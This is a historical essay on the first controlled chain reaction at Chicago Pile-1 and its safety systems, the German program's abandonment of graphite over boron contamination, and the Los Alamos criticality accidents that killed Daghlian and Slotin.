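At 9:45 a.m. Fermi had the motor-driven rods withdrawn. Shortly after ten, Walter Zinn pulled out a weighted emergency rod, which the group called Zip, and tied it to the balcony rail. At 10:37 Weil drew his rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The counters clicked faster. Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where the pen would level off, and it leveled off there a few minutes later.

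They repeated this step all morning, moving the rod by a foot or six inches at a time. Each step tested the law of subcritical multiplication while the pile was still safe, and Fermi's predictions were right every time. At 11:35, after a check of the controls, the intensity was climbing again when an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile. Someone had set the rod's trip point too low, and Fermi stopped the experiment for lunch.

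By 2:50 the counters could hardly keep up, and the group had to change the recorder's scale. At 3:25 (now officially 3:36), Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out one more foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project, that this time the trace would not level off. He checked the growth rate with his slide rule for several minutes. It stayed constant, which meant the growth was exponential and the reaction was sustaining itself.

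Accounts differ on how long the pile then ran. The Department of Energy says it ran for 28 minutes, until Fermi called for Zip at 3:53, although that is only 17 minutes after the official time. The Nuclear Museum says Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes, and Physics Today (2015) gives 4.5 minutes at about half a watt.

Fermi's report is the best evidence, but it gives no duration for the run. It describes the intensity rising exponentially to about half a watt, when the automatic safety device tripped and the rods went in. This rules out both 4.5 minutes at a steady half watt and 28 minutes of growth at the pile's full rate. At that rate the power doubled every 87 seconds, so in 28 minutes it would have grown about 650,000-fold, from a starting level below a millionth of a watt. By Fermi's conversion from foil activity to power, the pile was already producing ten times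 that when it was 15 layers high.

With the rod only partly out, the power could have grown slowly enough for the climb to last 28 minutes, or that figure may include time before the pile became supercritical. A final climb of a few minutes fits the physics more easily, but neither duration is certain. The half-watt figure is as accurate as Fermi's conversion, which assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission. On who stopped the reaction, Fermi's report deserves more weight than interviews from four years later, though he may well have called for Zip as the automatic rods went in.

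On December 12 the group ran the pile at about 200 watts for about 45 minutes. They went no higher because the pile had no shielding, and they had to keep the radiation outside the building well below the level they considered tolerable. They measured 50 milliroentgens a minute near the pile and a thousandth of that on the nearest sidewalk.

### The protections

Fermi's instrument group wrote that their "initial lack of knowledge" about the pile had led them to build an elaborate system of controls. The simplest were strips of wood or metal carrying cadmium, which the group slid into slots through the graphite. Any one strip could bring the finished pile below critical, and they normally left several in.

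During a run, electrically operated catches held two safety rods outside the pile. If any one of three neutron detectors registered too high an intensity, its relay broke the circuit to the catches, and weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds. Loss of current to a catch had the same effect. The group called this circuit the "SCRAM" line, and "scram" is still the word for a rapid shutdown. A high reading also drove in a motorized regulating rod of boron steel, which took 20 seconds.

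The other protections needed people to operate them. Zinn could release Zip by hand. Norman Hilberry, the head of procurement, stood by with an axe to cut the rope if anything went wrong. Argonne National Laboratory's *Atoms forge a Scientific Revolution* recounts that he later said he had felt "silly as hell" because everyone knew the science was sound. On a platform above the pile, three men waited to flood it with a cadmium salt solution if the rods failed.

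These layers were only partly independent, because all of them worked by putting cadmium or boron into the pile to absorb slow neutrons. Relying on the same mechanism was a modest risk, since the daily checks during construction had already shown what cadmium did. The builders also worried that the wooden frame might warp and displace the graphite around the rods, so they supported that side of the pile on a graphite pier. If the rod slots had jammed anyway, the liquid absorber could still have reached the uranium.

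### Which errors could they have survived?

An error in the predicted critical size was the easiest to survive, because the group used nightly readings to correct it before the pile became critical. The group could also have coped with a much smaller share of delayed neutrons. With a share of only 0.1%, the pile's power at k = 1.0006 would still have taken about eight seconds to double.

Without delayed neutrons, the doubling time would have been 1.2 seconds. The power would have risen from half a watt to less than two watts by the time the safety rods were in. If the rods had failed and Hilberry had needed ten seconds to cut the rope, it would have reached about 200 watts, the level at which the group deliberately ran the pile ten days later. After thirty seconds it would have been approaching tens of megawatts. Delayed neutrons made the experiment comfortable to control, but the group would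 probably have survived if the theory about them had been wrong.

They had this much margin because they stopped building one layer past the critical point. About six more layers would have taken the pile to prompt critical with the cadmium out. A sphere of the full planned size, made of the same mixture, would have had a k-effective of about 1.01. A strip that could barely shut down the real pile would have been far too weak to shut down that sphere.

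The protections could have dealt with an unknown effect that raised k slowly, since the detectors would have registered the growth in time for the rods to act. They would have been far less useful against a sudden jump. If some unrecognized process had suddenly raised k to 1.01 while the pile was at half a watt, the power would have multiplied about 1,300 times, to some 600 watts, in the two seconds before the safety rods arrived. The rods might have stopped it there if they absorbed enough neutrons. The men with the rope, the axe and the cadmium solution would have been too late, because the power would have reached around 30 megawatts after five seconds. With a jump to 1.02, even two seconds would have been too long. Only physics could rule out such a jump, by showing that nothing in a pile of cold graphite and uranium could add that much to k so quickly.

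Low power also made the pile safer by limiting what an unknown effect could do. The 200-watt run released only enough heat to warm the whole pile by about two thousandths of a degree, so heating could hardly have affected the chain reaction. But at such low power, neither run could reveal much about how a large reactor would behave when hot or after months of operation.

### Why build it in a city?

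Compton had meant to put the pile in a new building in the Argonne Forest, outside Chicago. A labor dispute delayed construction, and in early November Fermi proposed the court under the stands instead. Compton had predicted a chain reaction by January 1, 1943, and did not want to wait.

Compton's case for going ahead rested on Fermi's calculations and the slowness of the reaction. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* quotes him as writing that if the expected behavior "proved correct", there would be "ample time for adjustments". He did not ask the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, who had trained as a lawyer and was, in Compton's view, "in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". Compton reasoned that Hutchins could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

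He didn't tell his own superiors either. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the S-1 Executive Committee, which oversaw the atomic program, was alarmed to learn where he was building the pile. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, had not known. The city's mayor, Edward Kelly, also didn't know, according to WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project’s Work In Chicago?*, which attributes the secrecy to fear of a German bomb.

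The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission accepted that Fermi had given Compton good reason to rule out a runaway reaction. They still called the decision a gamble, "a possibly catastrophic experiment in one of the most densely populated areas" of the country (quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*). Both judgments are fair. Compton was right about the delayed neutrons, and the pile had more room for error than his argument required. But everyone who vouched for its safety also wanted to run it, and nobody with the power to refuse had a chance to question them beforehand. In February 1943 Groves ordered the pile moved to the Argonne site, where the group rebuilt it behind five feet of concrete.

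## Why did the German program give up graphite?

Chicago Pile-1 worked because its graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to leave a small surplus. Almost two years earlier, in January 1941, the physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg had measured the absorption of the purest graphite they could get in quantity and concluded that it would leave no surplus. They belonged to the "Uranium Club", a loose group of German institutes that had been studying fission for the Army Ordnance Office since September 1939. Many later writers treated their result as a blunder that kept Germany from building a reactor. Recent work has largely cleared them, even though their figure for carbon was more than twice the true one.

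### The graphite sphere

Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading theorist, estimated in December 1939 that a carbon atom has an absorption cross section of 3 millibarns for slow neutrons. Bothe and Jensen (1941), in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*, tested this estimate with Siemens-Plania electrographite, a pure industrial graphite made for electrodes. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, translated the 1941 report into English and simulated the experiment on a computer.

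Bothe and Jensen stacked graphite blocks into a sphere 110 centimeters across, with a radon-beryllium neutron source at the center. They covered the sphere with rubber and lowered it into a tank of water. Neutrons that left the sphere slowed down in the water, and some returned to the graphite. To single out these returning neutrons, they took every reading twice, with and without a layer of cadmium around the graphite. The cadmium kept the returning neutrons out, so the difference between the two readings was those neutrons' contribution.

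If graphite absorbed nothing, the returning neutrons would spread evenly through the sphere. Absorption thins them out toward the center. The amount of thinning gives the diffusion length, L, a measure of how far a slow neutron gets before something absorbs it. At a distance r from the center, the density of returning neutrons, relative to the center, is

(L / r) × sinh(r / L)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, a standard function that grows faster and faster. The detectors were small patches of dysprosium, which worked like Fermi's indium foils, placed 6 and 50 centimeters from the center. Heisenberg's 3 millibarns implied an L of 61 centimeters, and the outer detector should then have registered about 1.11 times as many returning neutrons as the inner one. The average over several runs was 1.36, give or take 0.05. That corresponds to an L of about 36 centimeters.

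The measurement was difficult because most of the slow neutrons in the sphere had never left it. In one run the inner detector gave 31,850 without cadmium and 26,820 with it, so the returning neutrons accounted for only 5,030. An error of 1% in either reading would have changed that difference by 5 or 6%.

To get from L to a cross section, think of a slow neutron as taking a random walk. The length of each step depends on the scattering cross section, σs, and the number of steps before the walk ends depends on the absorption cross section, σa. With N atoms per cubic centimeter,

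L² = 1 / (3 × N² × σs × σa), so σa = 1 / (3 × N² × σs × L²)

The Siemens graphite had a density of 1.68 grams per cubic centimeter, which makes N about 8.42 × 10²². Bothe and Jensen took σs to be 4 barns, as Heisenberg had. With an L of 36 centimeters, σa comes to about 9.1 millibarns; Park and colleagues give 9.2. On these figures, a neutron traveled on average about 3 centimeters between collisions and about 13 meters in total before a nucleus absorbed it.

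### The ash test

The 9.2 millibarns included absorption by any impurities in the graphite. To find out how much was due to carbon, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a disk, and measured how many slow neutrons the disk absorbed. If impurities in the ash had caused all the absorption above Heisenberg's 3 millibarns, the disk should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only about 7%. They subtracted about 1.7 millibarns for the ash, which left 7.5 for carbon, give or take 1.

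This subtraction assumed that every important impurity had stayed in the ash. They had a reasonable argument for this, since the factory had already heated the graphite to a much higher temperature than their furnace reached, and anything that could evaporate should have been gone. They had most reason to fear boron, which absorbs slow neutrons very strongly, but the spectroscopist Hermann Schüler had found none in graphite from an earlier experiment of Bothe's.

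Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in the program, had calculated in April 1940 that a stack of alternating uranium and carbon layers would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's cross section reached 7.8 millibarns. Pure carbon, at 7.5 millibarns, was under this limit by much less than the measurement uncertainty, and the actual graphite, at 9.2, was over it. Bothe and Jensen concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

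### How it became "Bothe's mistake"

Heisenberg did much to spread the idea that Bothe had made an error. In a 1947 article in *Nature*, he blamed either impurities or flaws in the theory. In 1967 he told an interviewer that Bothe had left air between the blocks and that the nitrogen in it had absorbed neutrons. Other writers repeated this or said that Bothe had failed to notice boron. After analyzing the experiment in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, Reed (2020) judged it well designed and well executed but spoiled by impurities. He thought that the decision to abandon graphite set the German program back irreparably.

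Air in the graphite can't explain the excess absorption. A nitrogen atom absorbs slow neutrons several hundred times as readily as a carbon atom, but a given volume of air contains very few atoms. Even if air had filled every pore, about a quarter of the graphite's volume, it would have added only about 0.2 millibarns. Park and colleagues also reject the air explanation, but one of their arguments is misleading. They write that 1% air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, which is true only if air supplies 1% of the atoms. That would require a stack made mostly of air. Their better argument is that boron and cadmium account for the excess absorption almost exactly.

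### Seven atoms in a million

Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron by vaporizing samples of Bothe's graphite in an electric arc and looking for boron's lines in the spectrum. In April 1941 he could only put the amount at between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms. About 9 would explain the whole gap between Bothe's result and Heisenberg's estimate. By March 1942 he had narrowed the range to between 6 and 8. Such small amounts were close to the limit of what anyone could detect. His copper electrodes contained traces of boron, and so did the sugar carbon he wanted to use as a boron-free standard, until he found a purer brand of sugar.

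Park and colleagues used Hanle's results in their simulation. Carbon's neutron absorption cross-section is 3.15 millibarns. A boron atom's is about 200,000 times as large, so seven boron atoms per million add 4.3 millibarns. A trace of cadmium brings the total to 7.7 millibarns, more than half of it from boron.

Bothe's neutron readings also give 7.7 with the modern scattering cross section of 4.93 barns. He used 4 barns, a value that came from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935. If atoms scatter neutrons more often, a neutron travels less far between collisions and collides more times in covering a given distance. The same diffusion length then implies less absorption per atom. Fermi's group relied on the same 1935 measurement, so their absorption cross sections for graphite were also about a fifth too high.

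Most of the boron had escaped while the graphite was burning. When a factory heats coke (the carbon-rich residue of oil or coal) to make graphite, boron carbide in the coke breaks down at about the temperature at which the graphite crystals form. Single boron atoms take the place of carbon atoms inside the crystals, and even great heat can't drive them out. When the crystals burn, the boron escapes as an oxide vapor. Nobody understood this until the 1950s, and chemists had announced the discovery of one of the two oxides only three months before Bothe's experiment. Hanle suggested in April 1941 that boron might have escaped this way, but Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's results. In a 1944 article, Bothe acknowledged a small possibility that traces of boron had not remained in the ash.

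In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) call the measurement "absolutely correct" and the choice of heavy water right, a marked change from Reed's position in 2020. This is too generous to the experiment as a whole. The diffusion length was right and the cross section of the Siemens graphite was about a fifth too high, but the figure for pure carbon was wrong by a factor of more than two. The last error mattered because it made the absorption look like an unchangeable property of carbon, when most of it came from a contaminant.

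### The same puzzle in New York

The Americans first erred in the opposite direction. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured about four tons of commercial graphite at Columbia and reported an absorption cross section of 3.0 millibarns for carbon. This is close to the true value for pure carbon, but their graphite was impure and its value was probably above 5. Park and colleagues trace the error to Fermi's use of cadmium to separate slow neutrons from faster ones. He assumed that cadmium absorbed only the slow ones, but it also absorbs some slightly faster ones, which carbon captures less readily, so his average for slow neutrons was too low. When Fermi's colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

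This mistake helped the American program. According to Reed, the head of the government's Uranium Committee reported in July 1940 that Fermi's carbon measurements looked promising, and a $140,000 budget for further research followed. In France, Hans von Halban's group had tested a graphite column in Grenoble in late 1939, but the absorption had apparently looked too high for graphite to be useful.

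In the first days of January 1941, two weeks before Bothe and Jensen finished their report, Fermi tested the ash of graphite from the Speer Carbon Company and ran into the same puzzle. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, had measured the boron in this graphite with a spectroscope, and his figure implied an absorption of 1.22 millibarns. Fermi measured only 0.53 in the ash. Leo Szilard wrote to MacPherson that perhaps two thirds of the boron had vaporized when the graphite was burned. MacPherson replied that any such loss would be small "for theoretical reasons", much as Bothe had argued. Szilard kept asking manufacturers about boron until National Carbon told him that making boron-free graphite would take more research than the company wanted to do.

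*Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (EPJ H, 2025) goes too far in saying that these tests dissuaded both Bothe and Fermi from using graphite. Szilard did tell his funders in February 1941 that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising, but Fermi's group was stacking uranium and graphite at Columbia that summer.

A better raw material solved the problem. In the winter of 1941–42, Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison visited Speer's works in Pennsylvania. The company had found that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery made unusually good electrodes, and this coke also happened to contain very little boron. The two physicists persuaded Speer to stop lining its furnaces with cheaper coke and pitch, which contaminated the product. The change halved the yield, but in May 1942 a test pile with the new graphite reached a k of 0.995.

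Speer was too small to supply a full-size pile, so Hilberry used the highest wartime priority rating to take over capacity at National Carbon. The company raised its peak furnace temperature from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees Celsius and doubled the heating time, which boiled off most of the metal impurities. It also had its workers' clothes washed with boron-free soap. According to the corrected figures, the Kendall coke lowered the graphite's neutron absorption by 1.0 millibarn and the hotter furnaces lowered it by another 0.4.

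### Could a German graphite pile have worked?

Fermi's oxide lattice lost 13 slow neutrons, nearly all of them to the graphite, for every 87 that the uranium absorbed. The Siemens graphite had an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for Fermi's best, so using it in the same lattice would have raised the loss from 13 to about 24. By this estimate, the uranium's share of the slow neutrons would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.78, and k-infinity would have fallen in proportion, from 1.04 to 0.93.

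The table gives the same estimate for other graphites, using absorption figures that Park and colleagues corrected. The boron column gives the amount of boron, by mass, that would absorb as much as all the impurities together.

| Graphite | Absorption (millibarns) | Boron equivalent (parts per million) | Estimated k-infinity in Fermi's oxide lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 | 1.07 |
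| National Carbon, purified, Kendall coke | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.04 (measured) |
| Speer, Kendall coke | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| National Carbon, ordinary | 5.5 | 3.4 | 0.99 |
| Siemens | 7.7 | 6.6 | 0.93 |

The method is crude, but its value for the Speer graphite agrees with the 1.03 that Fermi measured. It also suggests that the Americans came close to failing, because this lattice would not have become critical at any size with ordinary commercial graphite.

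The Germans could have raised k by choosing a different lattice, with less graphite for each ton of uranium or with metal instead of oxide. Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, calculated the dimensions of a reactor moderated with Bothe's graphite and concluded that one could have been built. Park and colleagues cite the same calculation as evidence that such a reactor would have been too much larger than Chicago Pile-1 to be practical. Both conclusions can be true if a better lattice would have brought k-infinity only slightly above one. At 1.005, for example, the formula for a bare sphere gives a radius of roughly 12 meters and more than thirty times the volume of Chicago Pile-1. That pile used 5.6 tons of uranium metal and 36 of oxide, while Popp and colleagues put Germany's entire wartime output of the metal at about 13.7 metric tons.

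Better graphite would have been hard to get. Siemens had made its best grades from American petroleum coke, but those imports stopped in January 1940. German coke came increasingly from coal, which usually contains more boron, and the steel industry was already short of coke. In early 1940, Georg Joos, Hanle's colleague at Göttingen, heated graphite rods with a current of 300 amperes, but the boron remained. A process for removing boron with chlorine gas came only in 1947.

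One piece of evidence on the other side is a 1947 letter to Heisenberg from Erich Höhne, a former Siemens-Plania director. Höhne wrote that his firm could have made purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but that nobody had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have removed the metals but left the boron. They are probably right about the chemistry, and a small scientific batch is far less than the hundreds of tons that a pile needs. Still, the letter suggests that German physicists pressed their supplier less than Szilard pressed his.

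### The turn to heavy water

It is not clear when the Army chose heavy water. Popp and colleagues date the decision to May 1940, but they also write that it rested on Bothe and Jensen's measurement, which came eight months later. The Army may already have preferred heavy water for other reasons. Germany had just occupied Norway, which had the world's only large heavy-water plant, and the German navy wanted compact reactors for ships. In February 1940 Heisenberg also doubted that pure carbon would be enough, even at 3 millibarns, unless the uranium was arranged in layers.

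Bothe's result was still part of the case against graphite in February 1942, when the Army reviewed the whole program. The reviewers knew about the boron by then, and wrote that the true cross section of carbon was probably lower than 7.5 millibarns. But they thought carbon would hardly do as a moderator because there was no practical way to make it purer. This is the strongest evidence against the story that Germany gave up graphite because of Bothe's mistake, since the Army learned of the error and still rejected graphite. By this time the Army also wanted only projects that would help in the current war. It handed the program over to a civilian ministry, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water.

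The heavy-water work went well at first. Popp and colleagues note that Heisenberg and Robert Döpel measured a net gain of neutrons in a heavy-water pile in Leipzig around May 1942, about the same time Fermi first did so with graphite. The Leipzig pile needed only 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's test pile contained 32 metric tons of graphite. But the Americans could get ten times as much graphite within months, and the Germans could not do the same with heavy water.

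The German program's last and best attempt at a reactor, B8, was in a rock cellar in the southern German village of Haigerloch in April 1945. Heisenberg's team hung 664 uranium cubes on chains from a lid and lowered them into a tank of heavy water. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* describes the chains as made of aircraft cable. Blocks of Siemens graphite surrounded the tank to reflect neutrons back into it. The pile multiplied neutrons from a source but did not become critical.

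Heisenberg later wrote that slightly more uranium, or an increase in volume of "not quite half", would probably have been enough to make the pile critical. In *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, Park, Zhao and colleagues reconstructed the pile and found a k-effective of 0.938. To reach 1, it would have needed at least 1,500 cubes and 3,390 liters of heavy water, about two and a half times the 1,400 liters it had. Germany acquired only about 2,640 liters at that purity during the whole war. A rival group under Kurt Diebner had kept about half of what was left, but even pooling everything would not have been enough. The simulation used a neutron absorption cross-section of 12.2 millibarns for the Siemens graphite, a figure from an early draft of the graphite study that was later lowered to 7.7. The real k-effective was therefore probably a little above 0.938, though graphite outside the core can't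 have made up the whole shortfall.

### Would a test lattice have changed the decision?

In June 1940, after an inconclusive trial with a cube of less pure graphite, Bothe wrote that the most sensible next step was to build a "machine" from uranium oxide and carbon immediately. It seems nobody did. Park and colleagues state that the program began testing carbon in layers with uranium in 1940, but they describe no such pile, and the German reports they translate contain no results from one. The closest thing to such a pile that Bothe mentioned in 1941 was a set of measurements Paul Harteck's group in Hamburg had made using carbon dioxide, which he thought were compatible with his own.

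Measuring k in a lattice of uranium and Siemens graphite would have been a better basis for a decision than measuring a single cross section. The result would have included the effect of the boron whether or not anyone had detected it. The experimenters also wouldn't have needed Höcker's limit, which depended on several other uncertain constants and on a calculation for infinite flat layers. Fermi's group judged its materials by measuring k in lattices, so its own wrong cross sections for carbon did no harm.

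But the result would probably have been discouraging. If the estimate of 0.93 is roughly right, a German test lattice would have shown that this graphite could not sustain a reaction, as Bothe had said. Fermi's first numbered test pile did worse, with a k of 0.87, but his group carried on because it blamed the cans and the oxide, which it could replace. A German group with the same k and Bothe's figure for carbon would have blamed the carbon. Measuring a whole assembly shows how far it falls short, but experimenters also need to know the parts well enough to judge whether they can close the gap.

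The Germans might therefore have learned more from another component measurement, this time on carbon without boron, than from a lattice. In March 1940 Joos had found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron, and he proposed having a chemical firm make a few kilograms of it for Heisenberg to test. A diffusion experiment like Bothe's would have required far more, since his sphere weighed over a ton. With a correct value for carbon, the physicists would still have had to find a source of pure graphite, but they would have known that it was worth looking for one.

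The Americans knew to look for boron because two measurements of the same graphite disagreed. MacPherson had detected boron with a spectroscope, but Fermi could not find it in the ash, and Szilard kept asking where it had gone. In Heidelberg, neither Schüler's spectroscopy nor the ash test revealed any boron, and Bothe took their agreement as confirmation that the graphite contained none.

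## Why did experimenters who knew the physics die at Los Alamos?

Bothe's wrong figure for carbon hurt nobody, but two physicists who understood chain reactions as well as almost anyone alive died after criticality experiments at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian in September 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946. Each was holding part of a reflector over a nearly critical ball of plutonium when the reflector part slipped. Two earlier accidents at the laboratory, in February and June 1945, killed nobody. Together, the four accidents give some idea of how much of the danger came from gaps in the physics.

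### How well could anyone calculate a critical mass?

Until late 1944 the laboratory had only small samples of its bomb materials, often a few milligrams. Theorists calculated critical sizes by hand from cross sections their colleagues had measured on these samples. When larger amounts of enriched uranium began to arrive, experimenters could check the calculations on real assemblies.

The bare uranium spheres they measured weighed up to about 15 kilograms. From the counts on the largest ones, Hutchinson and colleagues have since estimated a critical mass of 50.8 kilograms of pure uranium-235, give or take 2.5, compared with the modern value of 46.4. This estimate is about 10% too high, which is dangerous because anyone who relied on it would have thought they could safely add more metal than they could. For a sphere surrounded by tungsten carbide, a dense material that reflects neutrons well,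 the wartime estimate of 13.8 kilograms erred on the safe side, since a modern simulation gives 15.0.

The experimenters also had a rule for how critical mass changes with density, which now looks wrong. If a sphere's density doubles and its radius halves, a neutron still meets the same number of nuclei on its way out, so k stays the same. The sphere now has twice the density and an eighth of the volume, so it has a quarter of the mass. Critical mass is therefore proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the density. The wartime rule used an exponent of 1.4 instead of 2, so doubling the density would reduce the critical mass to 38% of its original value instead of 25%.

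Hutchinson and colleagues can't explain the exponent of 1.4. It was possibly chosen because both wartime reports they cite for it deal with spheres inside heavy reflectors. For those spheres, the square law holds only if the reflector is compressed along with the core. If only the core gets denser, its critical mass falls more slowly, so 1.4 may have fit those experiments fairly well and been wrong only for bare spheres. The mistake did little harm because most corrections were small. For Lady Godiva, a bare uranium sphere from the 1950s, the old exponents give a critical mass of 45.7 kilograms of pure uranium-235 and the new ones give 45.6.

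A group under Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists who had named fission, made similar measurements on uranium hydride. They had pressed this compound of uranium and hydrogen into small cubes with a plastic binder. The hydrogen slowed the neutrons, so they needed less uranium. They stacked the cubes inside various reflectors and extrapolated to the critical point, much as Fermi had done in Chicago:

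| Reflector | Wartime estimate (kg) | Modern simulation (kg) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beryllium oxide | 5.9 | 6.5 | −9% |
| Tungsten carbide | 12.6 | 12.8 | −1% |
| Natural uranium | 11.9 | 10.6 | +12% |
| Iron | 14.2 | 14.6 | −3% |
| None | 24.2 to 31.8 | 33.8 | −28% to −6% |

Frisch's group gave uncertainties of only 0.1 to 0.3 kilograms for the reflected assemblies, so two of the four estimates were off by much more than the group thought. Some of the disagreement may come from the simulations, since the wartime records describe the assemblies poorly. The theorists had done worse, and hydride needed more uranium than they had expected. This was one reason the laboratory gave up on hydride as a bomb material.

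A 10% error in critical mass corresponds to an error of roughly 3% in k. In plutonium, only about 0.2% of fission neutrons are delayed, so raising k by that much takes an assembly from critical to prompt critical. No calculation of the time could locate either point that precisely, so someone had to put the pieces together and watch the counters.

### Dragon

Frisch's group also used hydride in the first experiment to go past prompt critical on purpose. A bomb has to work on prompt neutrons alone, and the electronics of the time were too slow to confirm that fission happens as quickly as theory predicted. In October 1944 Frisch proposed dropping a slug of hydride through a hole in a slightly subcritical block of the same material. The assembly would be past prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second as the slug passed the middle. *Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues,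 2021) reprints a 1969 speech in which Frisch recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman had compared this to "tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon", and the group called the machine Dragon.

Frisch had thought carefully about how the experiment might fail, although the apparatus looked crude. He described a tower about 6 meters high, like an oil derrick, with mechanics' clamps holding parts together and a rope over pulleys to haul up the slug. The group first took subcritical measurements to learn how much the slug would add to k at each point as it passed through. They leaned the tower slightly so that the slug slid along its guides, because even a tiny sideways movement changed the size of the burst. Before each day's work they made dummy drops to check the slug's speed, which was always about 1% below that of free fall.

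Frisch worried more about the slug falling before the crew had adjusted the assembly than about it getting stuck. An electromagnet held the slug at the top, and the operator could not switch off the magnet until he had completed a set of checks. Once he released the slug, gravity reliably carried it into the assembly and out again.

The first burst past prompt critical, on January 18, 1945, warmed the hydride by about a thousandth of a degree. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) estimates that it produced 2 × 10¹¹ fissions. The size of a burst depended on how many neutrons were already present when the slug arrived. If the group hauled the slug up and dropped it again soon after a burst, they could use the delayed neutrons from that burst to start a larger one.

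The last burst, on February 11, produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, some 30,000 times as many as the first. The hydride cubes blistered and swelled, and the assembly expanded by an eighth of an inch. Nobody received any radiation. The group didn't regard this as an accident, and Hutchinson and colleagues accept that it may not meet the usual definition, since the experimenters had meant to go past prompt critical. Later reviewers include it among accidents because the burst was larger than expected and damaged the material.

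### The leaking box

The accident of June 6, 1945, came much closer to killing someone. The experimenters wanted to find the critical mass of enriched uranium metal surrounded by hydrogen-rich material. They stacked 35.4 kilograms of the uranium, in half-inch cubes and slightly larger blocks, into a rough sphere inside a polyethylene box. They filled the rest of the box with polyethylene, placed the box in a tank, and began to let in water.

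The assembly became critical before the water had covered the box. It had no shutdown device, and the valve for draining the tank was 15 feet from the one for filling it. The reaction went on for another 5 or 10 seconds and produced 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, enough to heat the uranium by about 200 degrees Celsius. Water boiling inside the box helped stop the reaction. Three people received doses of 66, 66 and 7.4 rep, an older unit of absorbed dose, and all survived. The laboratory was using the uranium again three days later.

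The experimenters examined the box and found that it was not watertight. They had allowed for water outside the uranium, which acts as a reflector, but water that seeps between the cubes also acts as a moderator. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a rough calculation that replaces the stack with nested uranium shells separated by narrow gaps. If the gaps are half a millimeter wide, filling them with water raises k from about 0.998 to 1.018. If they are a millimeter wide, it raises k from about 0.984 to 1.024. A watertight box might therefore have kept the assembly below critical, but perhaps only just.

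### The brick and the screwdriver

Daghlian and Slotin had their accidents with the same 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium, later nicknamed the demon core. It consisted of two nickel-coated hemispheres and was subcritical on its own, but a reflector could make it critical.

On August 21, 1945, Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks by hand around the plutonium core to form a reflector. According to Frisch, Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules. As he moved the last brick over the stack, which would have brought the reflector to 236 kilograms, he saw from his neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the center of the stack. He pushed it off at once and took the stack apart.

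The burst produced about 10¹⁶ fissions. McLaughlin and colleagues put Daghlian's dose at 510 rem, a unit that weights radiation by its effect on the body. Without treatment, 400 or 500 rem kills about half the people who receive it. Daghlian died 28 days after the accident, according to McLaughlin and colleagues, whose figure is more reliable than the "about 10 days" Frisch recalled in 1969. An Army guard who was in the building but had no part in the experiment received about 50 rem.

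McLaughlin and colleagues write that the assembly went past prompt critical. In October 1945 the laboratory repeated the experiment to estimate Daghlian's dose and measured about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, although this time k rose only 60% of the way from critical to prompt critical. An accident of roughly this size could therefore happen without prompt criticality if the pieces stayed together long enough.

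Slotin took over the critical assemblies group in late 1945. On May 21, 1946, he was showing several people how to bring the same core close to critical, this time inside two half-shells of beryllium. He held the upper shell with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge rested on the lower shell, and a screwdriver blade propped up the opposite edge. The upper shell slipped and closed over the core. Slotin threw it off, probably in less than half a second.

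This burst was smaller than Daghlian's, at 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, but Slotin's dose was about four times as large. McLaughlin and colleagues give 2,100 rem, which is consistent with the "over 1000" in Hutchinson and colleagues' account. Slotin's dose was larger probably partly because he had only a light beryllium shell between himself and the plutonium, while a thick wall of tungsten carbide had absorbed some of the radiation in Daghlian's case. Wartime dose estimates were also rough. Slotin died nine days after the accident, and the other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

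### Ignorance, uncertainty or a missing margin?

Neither man died from ignorance of the physics. Daghlian read his counters correctly and was withdrawing the brick because of what he saw. Frisch mentions only one thing Daghlian did not know, which was how slippery the tungsten carbide was. Slotin used a screwdriver because he knew what would happen if the shell closed. By Frisch's account, Fermi had also told him that he had "perhaps an even chance to survive" the work.

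Hutchinson and colleagues object to dismissing the four accidents as sloppy work. They say the assemblies combined several materials in complicated shapes, so nobody could calculate accurately when one would become critical. They add that thousands of troops were dying every day in 1945, which put the laboratory under immense pressure to hurry. This is a good defense of the early experiments. Frisch's group built Dragon in a few weeks and had to rush the trials because chemists were waiting to turn the uranium into metal for a bomb. In the June accident, a complicated geometry and an unnoticed leak mattered more than anyone's clumsiness.

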